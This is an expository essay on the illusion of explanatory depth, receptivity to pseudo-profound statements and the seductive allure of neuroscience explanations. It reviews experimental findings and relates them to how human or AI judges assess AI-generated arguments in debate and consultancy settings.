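# The illusion of explanatory depth and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements

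## What separates feeling that one understands from understanding?

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe that one can explain how something works in more detail than one actually can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to write an explanation. Zippers are a stock example, and *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) lists them alongside toilets, snow and earthquakes.

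Most adults have used a zipper thousands of times and feel that they know how it works, but many couldn't explain what happens inside the slider. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other. A Y-shaped channel in the slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that each tooth slips between two opposite teeth and its bump lodges in a hollow. When the slider moves back, a wedge inside it forces the rows apart. Someone who knows this can explain why an old zipper gapes open behind the slider (the slider has worn loose and no longer presses the teeth together) and why squeezing the slider with pliers often fixes it. Someone who has only pulled the tab may feel just as sure that they understand zippers, yet be unable to explain either.

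Pseudo-profound statements are grammatical sentences that sound deep but have no discernible meaning, and many people rate them as profound. This finding and the illusion of explanatory depth both matter to anyone who has to decide whether an explanation is right without being able to produce it. People and AI systems that check AI models' answers are often in that position.

### Understanding as something a person can do

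In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) argues that understanding is an ability, and follows Wittgenstein in rejecting the natural view that it is an experience, the moment when things fall into place. This ability rests on knowing how things depend on one another, that is, what would change if something else changed.

On this account, a person can show understanding in three ways. The first is to act on the thing successfully, for instance by repairing it when it fails. The second, which is possible even when the event is past or out of reach, is to predict how the thing will behave, including in conditions that have not come up. The third is to explain, which Ylikoski takes to mean answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. All three come in degrees. The more kinds of failure a mechanic can fix, or the more varied the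 "what if" questions a student can answer, the deeper the understanding. Some people predict and repair very well but can't put into words how they do it, which they would also need to do in science.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses car mechanics as an example. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and can predict how changing one part will affect the others. According to the entry, Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa reply that such abilities do not make understanding special, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice when it isn't. This dispute is about whether understanding differs in kind from knowledge, so these abilities can still serve as a practical test of understanding. Someone who cannot say what would happen if a zipper's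 slider were looser does not understand that part of the zipper.

Understanding also includes the ability to find errors in other people's explanations, which we need in order to judge them. This ability follows from the others, because a person who can work out what a mechanism would do under different conditions can notice when an explanation implies something else. So to understand something is to be able to explain it, predict new cases, answer "what if" questions and find errors. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped it, which may or may not accompany any of these abilities.

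### The case against trusting the feeling

When an explanation "feels right", people accept it and stop looking for a better one. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is a bad reason to accept anything. His first evidence is historical. Galen presumably felt it when he traced melancholy to black bile, and alchemists felt it about mechanisms that do not exist. Ptolemy was sure that the changing length of the days would make no sense unless the earth was at the centre of the universe.

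In Trout's view, two well-known biases produce much of the feeling of understanding, and one of them is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely they found various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered having given higher odds than they actually had to what they believed had happened, and lower odds to what they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 percent showed the bias. People who explain an event are always in the same position, because they already know the outcome. Once they have connected the events that led to it, the outcome seems to have been predictable all along, and they stop looking for causes.

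The other bias is overconfidence. In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein that Trout cites, people answered questions about causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or 99 percent confidence, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time. Their calibration, the match between their confidence and how often they were right, was poor. Training in a subject does not eliminate overconfidence, since physicists, economists and demographers have shown it within their own fields.

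People can also have the ability without the feeling. After listening to certain voices speak words over several days, people recognise words faster and with fewer errors when those voices speak them. They have learned each speaker's habits without knowing they were learning anything except the words. Trout counts this as a form of understanding without the feeling of understanding.

He concludes that the feeling of understanding reliably accompanies truth only when the person already has an accurate theory, and that even then the person is right because the theory is accurate, with the feeling adding nothing.

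### Why it may still be a useful cue

Part of this argument has weak support. Ylikoski points out that Trout cites no studies of explanation and relies instead on a general human bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists had by then disputed on methodological grounds. Keil's experiments better support the claim that the feeling misleads, because they find that people overestimate how well they can explain things but judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly well. The illusion does not seem to affect knowledge of capital cities, for example, and Meyers and colleagues use such exceptions to distinguish it from general overconfidence.

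The historical list has a different problem: it collects famous failures, so it can't show how often the feeling of understanding is wrong. Nobody records the ordinary occasions when someone correctly feels sure that the soup is salty because two cooks salted it. Trout himself grants that the feeling accompanied some very secure explanations, including Darwin's.

Even his figures on confidence can be read the other way. People who gave enormous odds were right more often than people who gave odds of 100 to 1. Their confidence was far too high at both levels, but it still gave some indication of which answers were correct.

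Ylikoski, drawing on Keil, describes the feeling of understanding as a signal that people know enough to go ahead. They need one because nobody has time to understand anything fully, and its absence is a sensible reason to hold back or keep looking. Satisfying curiosity is also pleasant, which gives people a motive to learn in the first place. The signal can serve these purposes without always being accurate, as long as wrongly feeling that one does or doesn't understand something doesn't do too much harm, and misjudging one's understanding of a zipper does none.

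*Making sense of understanding* (de Regt, 2004) took up Trout's challenge and defended understanding as something that matters for knowledge. Trout replied that de Regt had misread him by overlooking his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Regt also holds that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. How reliably the feeling indicates understanding, and in which circumstances, remains an open question for experiments. When Ylikoski wrote, he knew of no study that had tried to make people's sense of understanding more accurate for explanations. He doubted that this would be easy, because research on reading comprehension shows that people also misjudge how much they have taken in.

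### Two findings that people easily run together

The illusion of explanatory depth is a mistake about one's own knowledge. A zipper has a mechanism that an expert could describe, but a person with the illusion overestimates how much of it they could explain themselves.

Receptivity to pseudo-profound statements is a response to someone else's words, such as the invented sentence "Stillness is the horizon of every becoming." No expert could supply the missing detail, because there is none. Researchers call this bullshit receptivity and measure it as a person's average profundity rating of such sentences, usually on a 1-to-5 scale that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues introduced. Participants don't have to claim any knowledge. A person could be modest about how well they understand zippers and still find the sentence profound, or the reverse.

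In both the illusion of explanatory depth and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements, it may be that nothing prompts people to check their understanding. As Ylikoski notes, familiar things that behave as expected do not call for an explanation, so they never expose the limits of what a person knows. Explanations also have no obvious end point. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, but no comparable signal shows when an account of a zipper is complete. Readers may similarly accept a smooth, grammatical sentence because nothing prompts them to ask what it rules out or what would be different if it were false.

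This link is a hypothesis, which predicts that the same people should tend to show both effects and that asking people to explain should reduce both. It could well be wrong, because a reader who finds a meaningless sentence profound may simply be giving its writer the benefit of the doubt, which can't explain why people overestimate how well they understand a zipper.

### The judge who knows less than the arguer

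Here, a judge is the person or AI system that must decide whether an answer or argument is correct. Judges of AI arguments face both problems at once, because they read someone else's words and have to estimate how well they have followed them.

Scientists face a similar problem when they assess work outside their own speciality. Ylikoski observes that a scientist cannot use her own sense of understanding to judge what a colleague in another field understands, and that she knows too little of the field to test him. She relies on indirect signs such as reputation, and often has to take his word, although he has reasons to overstate what he knows. A judge of AI arguments may lack even the indirect signs. If two copies of one model argue for opposite answers, their reputations are identical, and the judge has to rely largely on how the arguments read.

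Researchers study this situation in two main arrangements. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each can point out mistakes in the other's case, and the judge then decides between them. In consultancy, one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge has to find any mistakes without an opponent's help.

People can decide correctly without understanding why they are right. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alison Hills describes someone who accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. This person may well be right, but has only a dim idea of how the duty to help supports that conclusion. Someone judging an argument can likewise accept a correct answer for a reason they could not use on the next question.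 The risk is that they will also accept a wrong answer when the argument for it reads equally well.

### Telling persuasion from information

If judges accept more correct answers when an AI system adds an explanation, the explanation may have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may have made them more willing to accept both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two possibilities.

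Let H be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and F the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity is discrimination, or how well the judge separates correct from incorrect answers. The second is the acceptance threshold, or how convincing an answer must seem before the judge accepts it. A judge with a lower threshold accepts more answers, both right and wrong.

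The formulas assume that every answer makes an impression of some strength on the judge, who accepts the answer if the impression exceeds c. Impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of d′/2 for correct answers and −d′/2 for incorrect ones. So z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers under each of three conditions.

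| Condition | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| With an informative explanation | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of correct answers from 69 to 84 percent and of incorrect answers from 31 to 50 percent. Participants' ability to discriminate between the two stays at 1.0, and only their threshold for accepting an answer falls. A test of correct answers alone would show a gain of 15 points, the same as the informative explanation produces.

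Accuracy, the share of right decisions, can also mislead because it depends on how many of the answers being judged are correct. When half are correct, the persuasive explanation lowers accuracy from 69 to 67 percent. If 90 percent were correct, the explanation would raise accuracy from 69 to about 81 percent for a judge with the same habits, and it would seem very helpful.

In debate, a judge must pick one of two answers, exactly one of which is correct, so they accept a wrong answer every time they reject a right one. F therefore equals 1 − H, and c is zero however credulous the judge is. Under the same assumptions, the d′ from the formula above also has to be divided by √2 before it is compared with a figure from consultancy.

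Neither d′ nor c measures calibration. The judge in the first row is correct 69 percent of the time, so that judge is well calibrated when reporting 70 percent confidence and poorly calibrated when reporting 95 percent, but d′ and c are the same in both cases.

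## How far do people overrate their grasp of how things work?

Calibration is easy to measure for capital cities, because people can say how sure they are and then give a name that is right or wrong. Understanding of how a zipper works is harder to score, so Rozenblit and Keil had people score themselves. Participants rated how well they understood a device, did a task that used that understanding, and then rated their understanding again.

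### The experiment, one rating at a time

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 from illustrated explanations of a crossbow that represented a low (1), middling (4) and high (7) understanding, according to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. This gave everyone roughly the same idea of what a 4 means.

Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of memory and the illusion, says that they next wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next. After each explanation, they rated their understanding of the item again.

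After that, participants answered a diagnostic question that required knowing a critical part of the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure with 83 students and asked, for example, how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber. Pulling the handle expands the space inside, which lowers the pressure there, so outside air flows in through a valve. People can leave the valve out of their own explanation without noticing, but they have to think about it to answer this question. Participants then gave another rating.

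Finally, they read a short explanation by an expert, then rated both how well they had understood the device beforehand and how well they understood it now.

Suppose someone rates their understanding of a zipper as 5 at the start, 4 after writing an explanation and 3 after the diagnostic question. After reading the expert's text, they decide that their earlier understanding deserved a 2 and their current understanding deserves a 6. Most researchers compare the starting rating with the one after writing, and would record a drop of 1. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the rating after the diagnostic question, and would record a drop of 2. The final 6 is a useful check, because someone who had only become gloomier about their abilities would have little reason to raise their rating again.

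Rozenblit and Keil used devices in their first six experiments, and people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell after they tried to explain how the devices worked. According to Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a post on a personal blog, Rozenblit and Keil also tried the procedure on other groups of people and on participants who knew beforehand that they would have to explain. The warning did not remove the illusion, which makes it harder to argue that people rate themselves carelessly because they expect no test.

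### What people overrate and what they don't

The next experiments applied the procedure to other kinds of knowledge. Participants rated how well they knew facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that ratings did not drop for procedures and dropped much less for facts and stories than for devices. Ratings did drop for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, as they had for devices. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that knowledge of causes is a special case.

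Procedures are an especially useful comparison because explaining one also means writing out a sequence of steps. In an example from Meyers and colleagues, people who have written out a method for baking chocolate chip cookies rate their knowledge of it no lower than before. They have carried out every step themselves, and the recipe is complete once the cookies are out of the oven. If asked why the dough spreads in the oven, the same people might well find that they know less than they thought. The kind of question therefore seems to matter more than the topic.

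Film plots may not be an exception after all. A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found the illusion for familiar films but, like the earlier work, not for common procedures. The film result is perhaps not so surprising, because retelling a plot means explaining why one event led to another, and a viewer can remember enjoying a heist film without remembering how the thieves got past the guards.

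Children show the illusion too. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) reported two studies of children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, one about devices and one about procedures. Second- and fourth-graders lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices after trying to explain them, but did not do so for procedures. By about age seven, then, children show the pattern that Rozenblit and Keil found in adults. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, researchers have reported the illusion in expert adults as well as novices.

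In 2014 Jonathan Kominsky and Keil extended the idea to the meanings of words. Most people would say they know what ferrets and weasels are, but many would struggle to name more than one or two differences between them. Kominsky and Keil found that adults and children overestimate how much they know about such differences, young children most of all. People can use both words well because zoologists can tell the animals apart, and it is easy to mistake the zoologists' knowledge for one's own.

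Matthew Fisher and Keil found something similar for arguments in the same year. People overrated how well they could justify a position they held, and caring about the issue made their self-assessment less accurate. Of these extensions, this one comes closest to the position of a judge who has to weigh arguments. Someone may feel they have excellent reasons for an answer and discover only when they try to write them down that they have just one reason, or a slogan.

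Wilson reports that other researchers have since found the illusion for political policies, economic and historical questions, and mental disorders. Some of these don't have a mechanism in the way a can opener does. Unless they turn out to share something else with devices, they weaken the claim that the illusion is limited to one special kind of knowledge.

### Why the first rating is too high

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. One is that people look at the parts they can see and neglect the hidden ones. A person holding a can opener can follow the handle to the gear and the gear to the wheel, and work out what each part does. This feels like knowledge held in memory, although much of it comes from looking at the can opener. When the person later has to explain the can opener without seeing it, they find that they have forgotten the gear.

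The last two of their twelve experiments looked for features that predict how confident people are at first and how far they overrate themselves. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms, as one would expect if people mistake what they can see for what they know. When a mechanism is hidden, it is more obvious to people that there are parts they haven't seen.

Another suggested cause is that people confuse levels of explanation, mistaking knowledge of what a thing does for knowledge of how it does it. Everyday language encourages the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks "How does this work?" This person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. So when a researcher asks people how well they understand how a speaker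 works, they may give themselves a 6 because they know which buttons to press. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who understand what they can observe of a natural phenomenon similarly tend to assume that they understand the underlying mechanism.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether the drop in people's ratings of their understanding after explaining a device depends on what they are first asked to rate. Some students rated their general understanding of each device, as in the original experiment, while others rated how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. All the students then explained a zipper and an air pump. Asking about the workings from the start made the drop smaller by about 0.6 standard deviations across the two devices. It eliminated the drop for the air pump and reduced it for the zipper. The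 groups were small and there were only two devices, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

They criticise Rozenblit and Keil on this basis, arguing that the instructions let people rate one kind of knowledge before explaining and another afterwards. But Rozenblit and Keil had proposed a similar cause themselves. Both sides think that people answer a question about mechanism with their knowledge of function, but they disagree about where the confusion comes from. The source matters because an illusion created by the questionnaire would be of little interest outside the laboratory, whereas people who also confuse the two in everyday life will turn down an expert's help, or vote on a policy, in the mistaken belief that they know how things work. The Bluetooth example suggests that the confusion is common in ordinary speech.

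Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla offered a more general account in 2010. They argued that people think too abstractly when they rate their own understanding. Someone who thinks of a zipper as a thing that closes a jacket won't notice the gaps in their knowledge until they think about its teeth and slider. If so, putting people in a concrete frame of mind should shrink the illusion, even if nobody mentions mechanisms, and in several of their six studies it did. They also found the illusion in people's understanding of political candidates' policies, where knowing how something functions and knowing how it works are harder to tell apart. The abstract-thinking account covers such cases more easily than an account based on devices.

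Rozenblit and Keil also attribute the illusion to explanations having no clear end point. Someone explaining a zipper can say that the slider pushes the teeth together and stop there, or go on to say why the teeth hold or why metal teeth keep their shape, and can feel finished at any of these points. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) likewise attributes the illusion to properties of explanatory understanding that other forms of knowledge lack.

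People may also count other people's knowledge as their own. Wilson describes experiments in which participants read about made-up phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily available, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Internet search may have the same effect. Keil sees a benefit in relying on other people's knowledge. People have only a rough framework of expectations about most things, but they can judge who knows the rest and rely on them, and a person who does this well rarely needs to know details such as how a zipper works.

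These causes are compatible, and each is supported by a different kind of experiment. The evidence for the visible-parts account comes mainly from comparing devices, which could also differ in other ways. The evidence on levels and on abstract thinking is stronger in this respect, because the researchers changed what participants were thinking about and the ratings then changed.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting a helicopter

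All of this work treats the drop in ratings as a sign that people have found a gap in their knowledge. Someone tries to explain how a zipper works, gets stuck at the slider, and lowers their rating of how well they understand zippers. If so, getting stuck on a zipper should not change anyone's rating of how well they understand helicopters, because it has not shown them a gap in what they know about helicopters.

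Meyers and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 240 people recruited online rated how well they understood six devices (a zipper, a speedometer, a sewing machine, a piano key, a quartz watch and a helicopter), explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device, but also for the other five. The researchers also had participants judge how similar the devices were, and found no sign that ratings fell more for devices similar to the one explained.

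This experiment had no group that rated the devices twice without explaining anything. In the second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, about half as much as those of people who gave an explanation, so part of the drop was not due to explaining. The difference between the groups was clear for devices that people had not explained, but only just reached statistical significance for the device they had explained (p = 0.046 on a one-tailed test).

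The third experiment, with 264 people, kept two devices and added snow, earthquakes, the effect of trade with China on the average American, and the effect of legal immigration on the US job market. As before, explaining one item lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others, even though the subjects were very different. Oddly, people who explained how a speedometer works or how snow forms rated their understanding of that item higher afterwards, but still rated everything else lower.

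More people seem to have dropped out when they had to write an explanation than when they had to copy a text, which could distort the comparison if the more self-critical people stayed. Meyers and colleagues reply that this imbalance was larger in the third experiment than in the second, but the effects were smaller.

Several things could explain why people rated their understanding of a zipper lower after copying a text about a room. Some may have thought a little longer the second time. Others may have taken the repeated question as a hint that they had rated themselves too highly. People also tend to give higher answers the first time they rate themselves on almost anything. Wilson mentions another possibility, regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly luck, so people who choose a 7 the first time will on average choose something lower the next time. *Illusions of Understanding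 in the Sciences* says that researchers still disagree about how much regression to the mean contributes to the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the drop in average ratings. It lowers high ratings but also raises low ones, so a whole group's average should stay about the same. It could lower the average only if researchers looked only at devices that people had rated highly. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, participants rated the same six items before and after, and the average still fell.

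The drop after copying was very small, about 0.1 standard deviations, and earlier studies with similar comparison groups had usually found none, so it is unlikely to account for the whole illusion. But it could account for much of a small effect, and without a similar comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of the drop in their experiment came from explaining.

### A gap, a loss of confidence or a new reading of the scale

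A drop in ratings could mean that people have discovered a gap in their knowledge of the thing they explained. They could also have lost confidence in general. Or their view of their own knowledge may be unchanged, and they may have only changed their minds about what the researcher means by "understanding".

The best evidence that people change how they read the scale comes from Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who found that telling people at the outset to rate their knowledge of the mechanism made the drop much smaller. This change would also explain why ratings of unrelated things fall, because someone who has learned to read the scale strictly after explaining zippers will do the same for helicopters. The lack of a drop for procedures fits too, since people have little to reinterpret when asked whether they know how to bake cookies.

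But before the first rating in their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told participants to consider whether they could explain the causal chain. Ratings still fell more after explaining than after copying. In Wilson's second experiment, participants came back after a week, and explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than in the first session, even though they had already been through the whole procedure and could have learned what the scale was for. A changed reading of the scale probably contributes to the drop, but these results are hard to explain if it is the only cause.

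A general loss of confidence would produce this spread to unrelated things. Meyers and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. People might hold many separate illusions, about things such as zippers and snow, and take a failure to explain one as a reason to doubt themselves about the rest. Or they might have a single general overconfidence, which a failure reduces. The two versions make different predictions only if some knowledge is free of the illusion, which is why knowledge of procedures has become important to the debate.

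Here the evidence conflicts. In an unpublished study by Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson, described by Meyers and colleagues, explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things about as much as a harder explanation did. Almost everyone can explain how to boil an egg, so if this result is right, people can lose confidence without failing to explain something. But the study had no group that explained nothing, so some of the drop may have come from rating things twice. In the Waterloo thesis, adding common procedures to the list made the illusion disappear. Including a recipe is unlikely to change how well people understand speedometers, so perhaps they rate items partly in comparison with each other, and a few easy ones change what they mean by a 5.

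A simple way to separate a discovered gap from a general loss of confidence would be to check whether ratings fall further for the explained item than for the rest. If people find a specific gap and also become more cautious in general, both should lower their rating of the explained item. Roeder found this larger drop in the first experiment of his 2016 dissertation. Wilson expected the same result when people rated twelve devices and explained six, but found a larger drop for the devices they had not explained. Meyers and colleagues could not tell which drop was larger.

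Differences in method may be part of the reason. Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate everything on one page, which encourages them to compare the items, whereas Rozenblit and Keil asked about each item straight after its explanation. Wilson's own experiment has a different weakness, the lack of a group that explained nothing, which Wilson considered irrelevant to whether the drop in ratings spreads. But if people lower their ratings merely because they are giving them a second time, some of the apparent spread would have happened without any explaining.

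The higher ratings for speedometers and snow suggest another reason for the confusion. Trying to explain something can expose gaps, but it can also remind people of things they had forgotten they knew, or let them work out a step they had never thought about. Someone who explains a speedometer fairly well will raise that rating, or lower it less, while becoming more cautious about everything else. What people discover about a specific item can therefore raise or lower their rating of it, and averaging over many people and items would hide this effect.

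### Comparing the ratings with the explanations

Self-ratings alone cannot show how far people overrate themselves. If a person's rating falls from 5 to 4 after they try to explain something, their original error may have been larger or smaller than one point. If an independent marker would give the explanation a 2, the first rating was three points too high. If the marker would give it a 5, the first rating was right and the second is too modest. Meyers and colleagues note that the average of two guesses is often better than either guess. The truth may therefore lie between the two ratings, and the lower one is not necessarily more accurate.

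A larger drop does not necessarily mean a worse explanation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some students to compare each device with similar ones before explaining it. For a zipper, students named buttons, Velcro and staples. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz hoped the comparison would bring out the causal relations between the device's parts and lead to better explanations. Contrary to the prediction, it made the drop larger. The comparison may not have helped, since most students said only that all these things hold something together. Or it may have shown them how much there was to explain, so that they judged a better explanation more harshly. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz could not tell which, because nobody had scored the explanations independently.

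In the Waterloo thesis, ChatGPT scored the explanations. The more people's first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, the more they lowered that rating afterwards, but only for the item they had explained. Earlier work by Wilson and Jessecae Marsh fits with this. How complete people thought their explanation was, and how many causal links it contained, predicted how far their rating of that device fell. But in Wilson's later experiment, the quality of people's explanations made no difference to how far the drop spread to other devices.

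Together these results favour the thesis's two-effects model. Trying to explain something lets people notice gaps in what they know about it, and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. Only the first effect depends on how good the explanation was.

The first effect calls for caution because its two measures share the first rating. The drop is the first rating minus the second, and the overestimate is the first rating minus the score. If someone happens to tick 6 when they would normally tick 5, both rise by a point. Over many people, such accidents produce a correlation even if nobody has discovered anything. They would not produce one for unexplained items, because the first rating of a helicopter doesn't affect how far someone overestimated their grasp of a zipper. So some of the pattern in the thesis could arise without any insight. The evidence would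 be more convincing if the second rating matched the scores better than the first, both in how high it was and in how it ranked people.

The scores need checking too. Mills and Keil had adults rate the children's explanations, and adults could at least look up how the device worked. A person or model scoring explanations has to detect that a smoothly written account of a zipper never mentions what holds the teeth together, which is the kind of omission the writers themselves overlooked.

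## What makes an explanation satisfying when it explains little?

Readers overlook gaps in explanations just as writers do. Suppose someone asks why people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and is told that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than when judging their own. This only repeats that people misjudge what others know, though it sounds like an explanation. A better answer would give a reason, such as that people find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Psychologists have found that some additions to circular answers like this one make readers more satisfied, even though the answers remain just as circular.

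### Mentioning the brain

Psychologists call this overestimate the curse of knowledge. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to read about 18 findings, including this one. For each finding they wrote a good explanation and a circular one, then added irrelevant neuroscience to a copy of each. In the copies about the curse of knowledge, they wrote that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This doesn't explain the curse, because some brain circuit has to be active whatever people think.

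*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the three groups in the original study: 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Novices and students found circular explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, while novices' ratings of good explanations stayed about the same. Experts did not rate circular explanations higher when neuroscience was added, and they rated good explanations lower. The students' result suggests that one course isn't enough to protect against the effect, though 22 people are too few to be sure.

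The added text also made the explanations longer, and people prefer longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists this among several preferences that can mislead, along with preferences for explanations that have more causes, give the phenomenon an empty label, or appeal to a purpose where there is none, such as saying that rain falls so that plants can grow. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not account for the effect of neuroscience. Technical vocabulary doesn't account for it either. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that any reference to the brain was enough, according to a summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*. When they had people choose between a good and a bad explanation, people usually chose the good one, except when only the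 bad one contained neuroscience.

Pictures of brains have been less persuasive than words. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made the information beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they pooled their data with those from the original study, the image raised ratings by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

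The effect of neuroscience text has held up better. Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which put the average effect of neuroscience on laypeople, from words and images together, at 0.25 standard deviations. That figure may be too high, because only one of the four unpublished studies known to the meta-analysts found a significant effect. Neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and comprehension by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09.

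In one of the pooled studies, by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, participants read about a flawed study. Adding neuroscience to the description raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, but did not change how well they detected the flaw, though better understanding should have helped them detect it.

Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered replication online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience to an explanation again raised its ratings mainly among people with less expertise. In their statistical model, the boost shrinks as expertise rises and becomes a penalty somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no sign that circular explanations gained more than good ones, but they had fewer than half of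 the 1,000 participants they had planned for and could have missed a modest difference. Expertise did not make people reliable judges either, since some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

Their classroom data are more puzzling. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, this time on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 alone and 0.28 with neuroscience, while the circular one averaged −0.04 alone and 0.07 with neuroscience. Adding the sentence about the brain thus lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely changed ratings of the circular one. This pattern may be due to the particular finding being explained, because ratings in the online experiment differed about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations. Results from an experiment that uses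 a single text can therefore easily be misleading.

### Is it the brain or any more basic science?

Neuroscience may appeal to readers because it describes the parts and processes underlying a psychological event. Explaining something by a more basic science is called reduction. Chemistry could add the same appeal to explanations in biology, and physics to explanations in chemistry. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this idea with 147 paid online workers and 112 undergraduates. They ordered six sciences from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Participants rated a good and a bad explanation from each science. Half of them read versions that also mentioned the next more basic science or, for physics, smaller particles and more basic forces. The versions differed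 in length by at most four words.

One item concerned male anole lizards, which bob their heads faster when another male appears. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory and bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that lizards commonly do this in the mating season. Both reductive versions ended with the statement that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones.

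Reductive explanations averaged 1.26 on the scale from −3 to 3, and the others averaged 1.04. The difference was barely statistically significant, and when each science was analyzed separately, it was clear only for psychology. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed differences in the same direction. Social science showed the opposite, with explanations averaging 1.13 without psychology and 0.90 with it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people have a low opinion of explanations in terms of persons. Participants also rated neuroscience as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than physics, so some of its appeal may come from its reputation.

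Among the online workers, reduction also made good and bad explanations harder to tell apart. Without it, they rated good explanations 1.71 and bad ones 0.52, a gap of 1.19. With it, the ratings were 1.80 and 0.99, a gap of 0.81. The gap shrank by about a third, which suggests that the workers became worse at distinguishing the explanations as well as readier to accept them, since greater generosity alone would have raised both ratings equally. When only the bad explanation was reductive, the gap was smaller still, at 0.72. However, good explanations had less room to rise because the scale stops at 3, and the undergraduates showed no clear difference of this kind.

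The lizard example also shows how hard it is to write a sentence that adds nothing. The right answer is aggression, which the bad explanation mentions only in the sentence about hormones. Experts had confirmed that the reductive sentences added no explanation, but an attentive reader could have inferred the right answer from the one about hormones.

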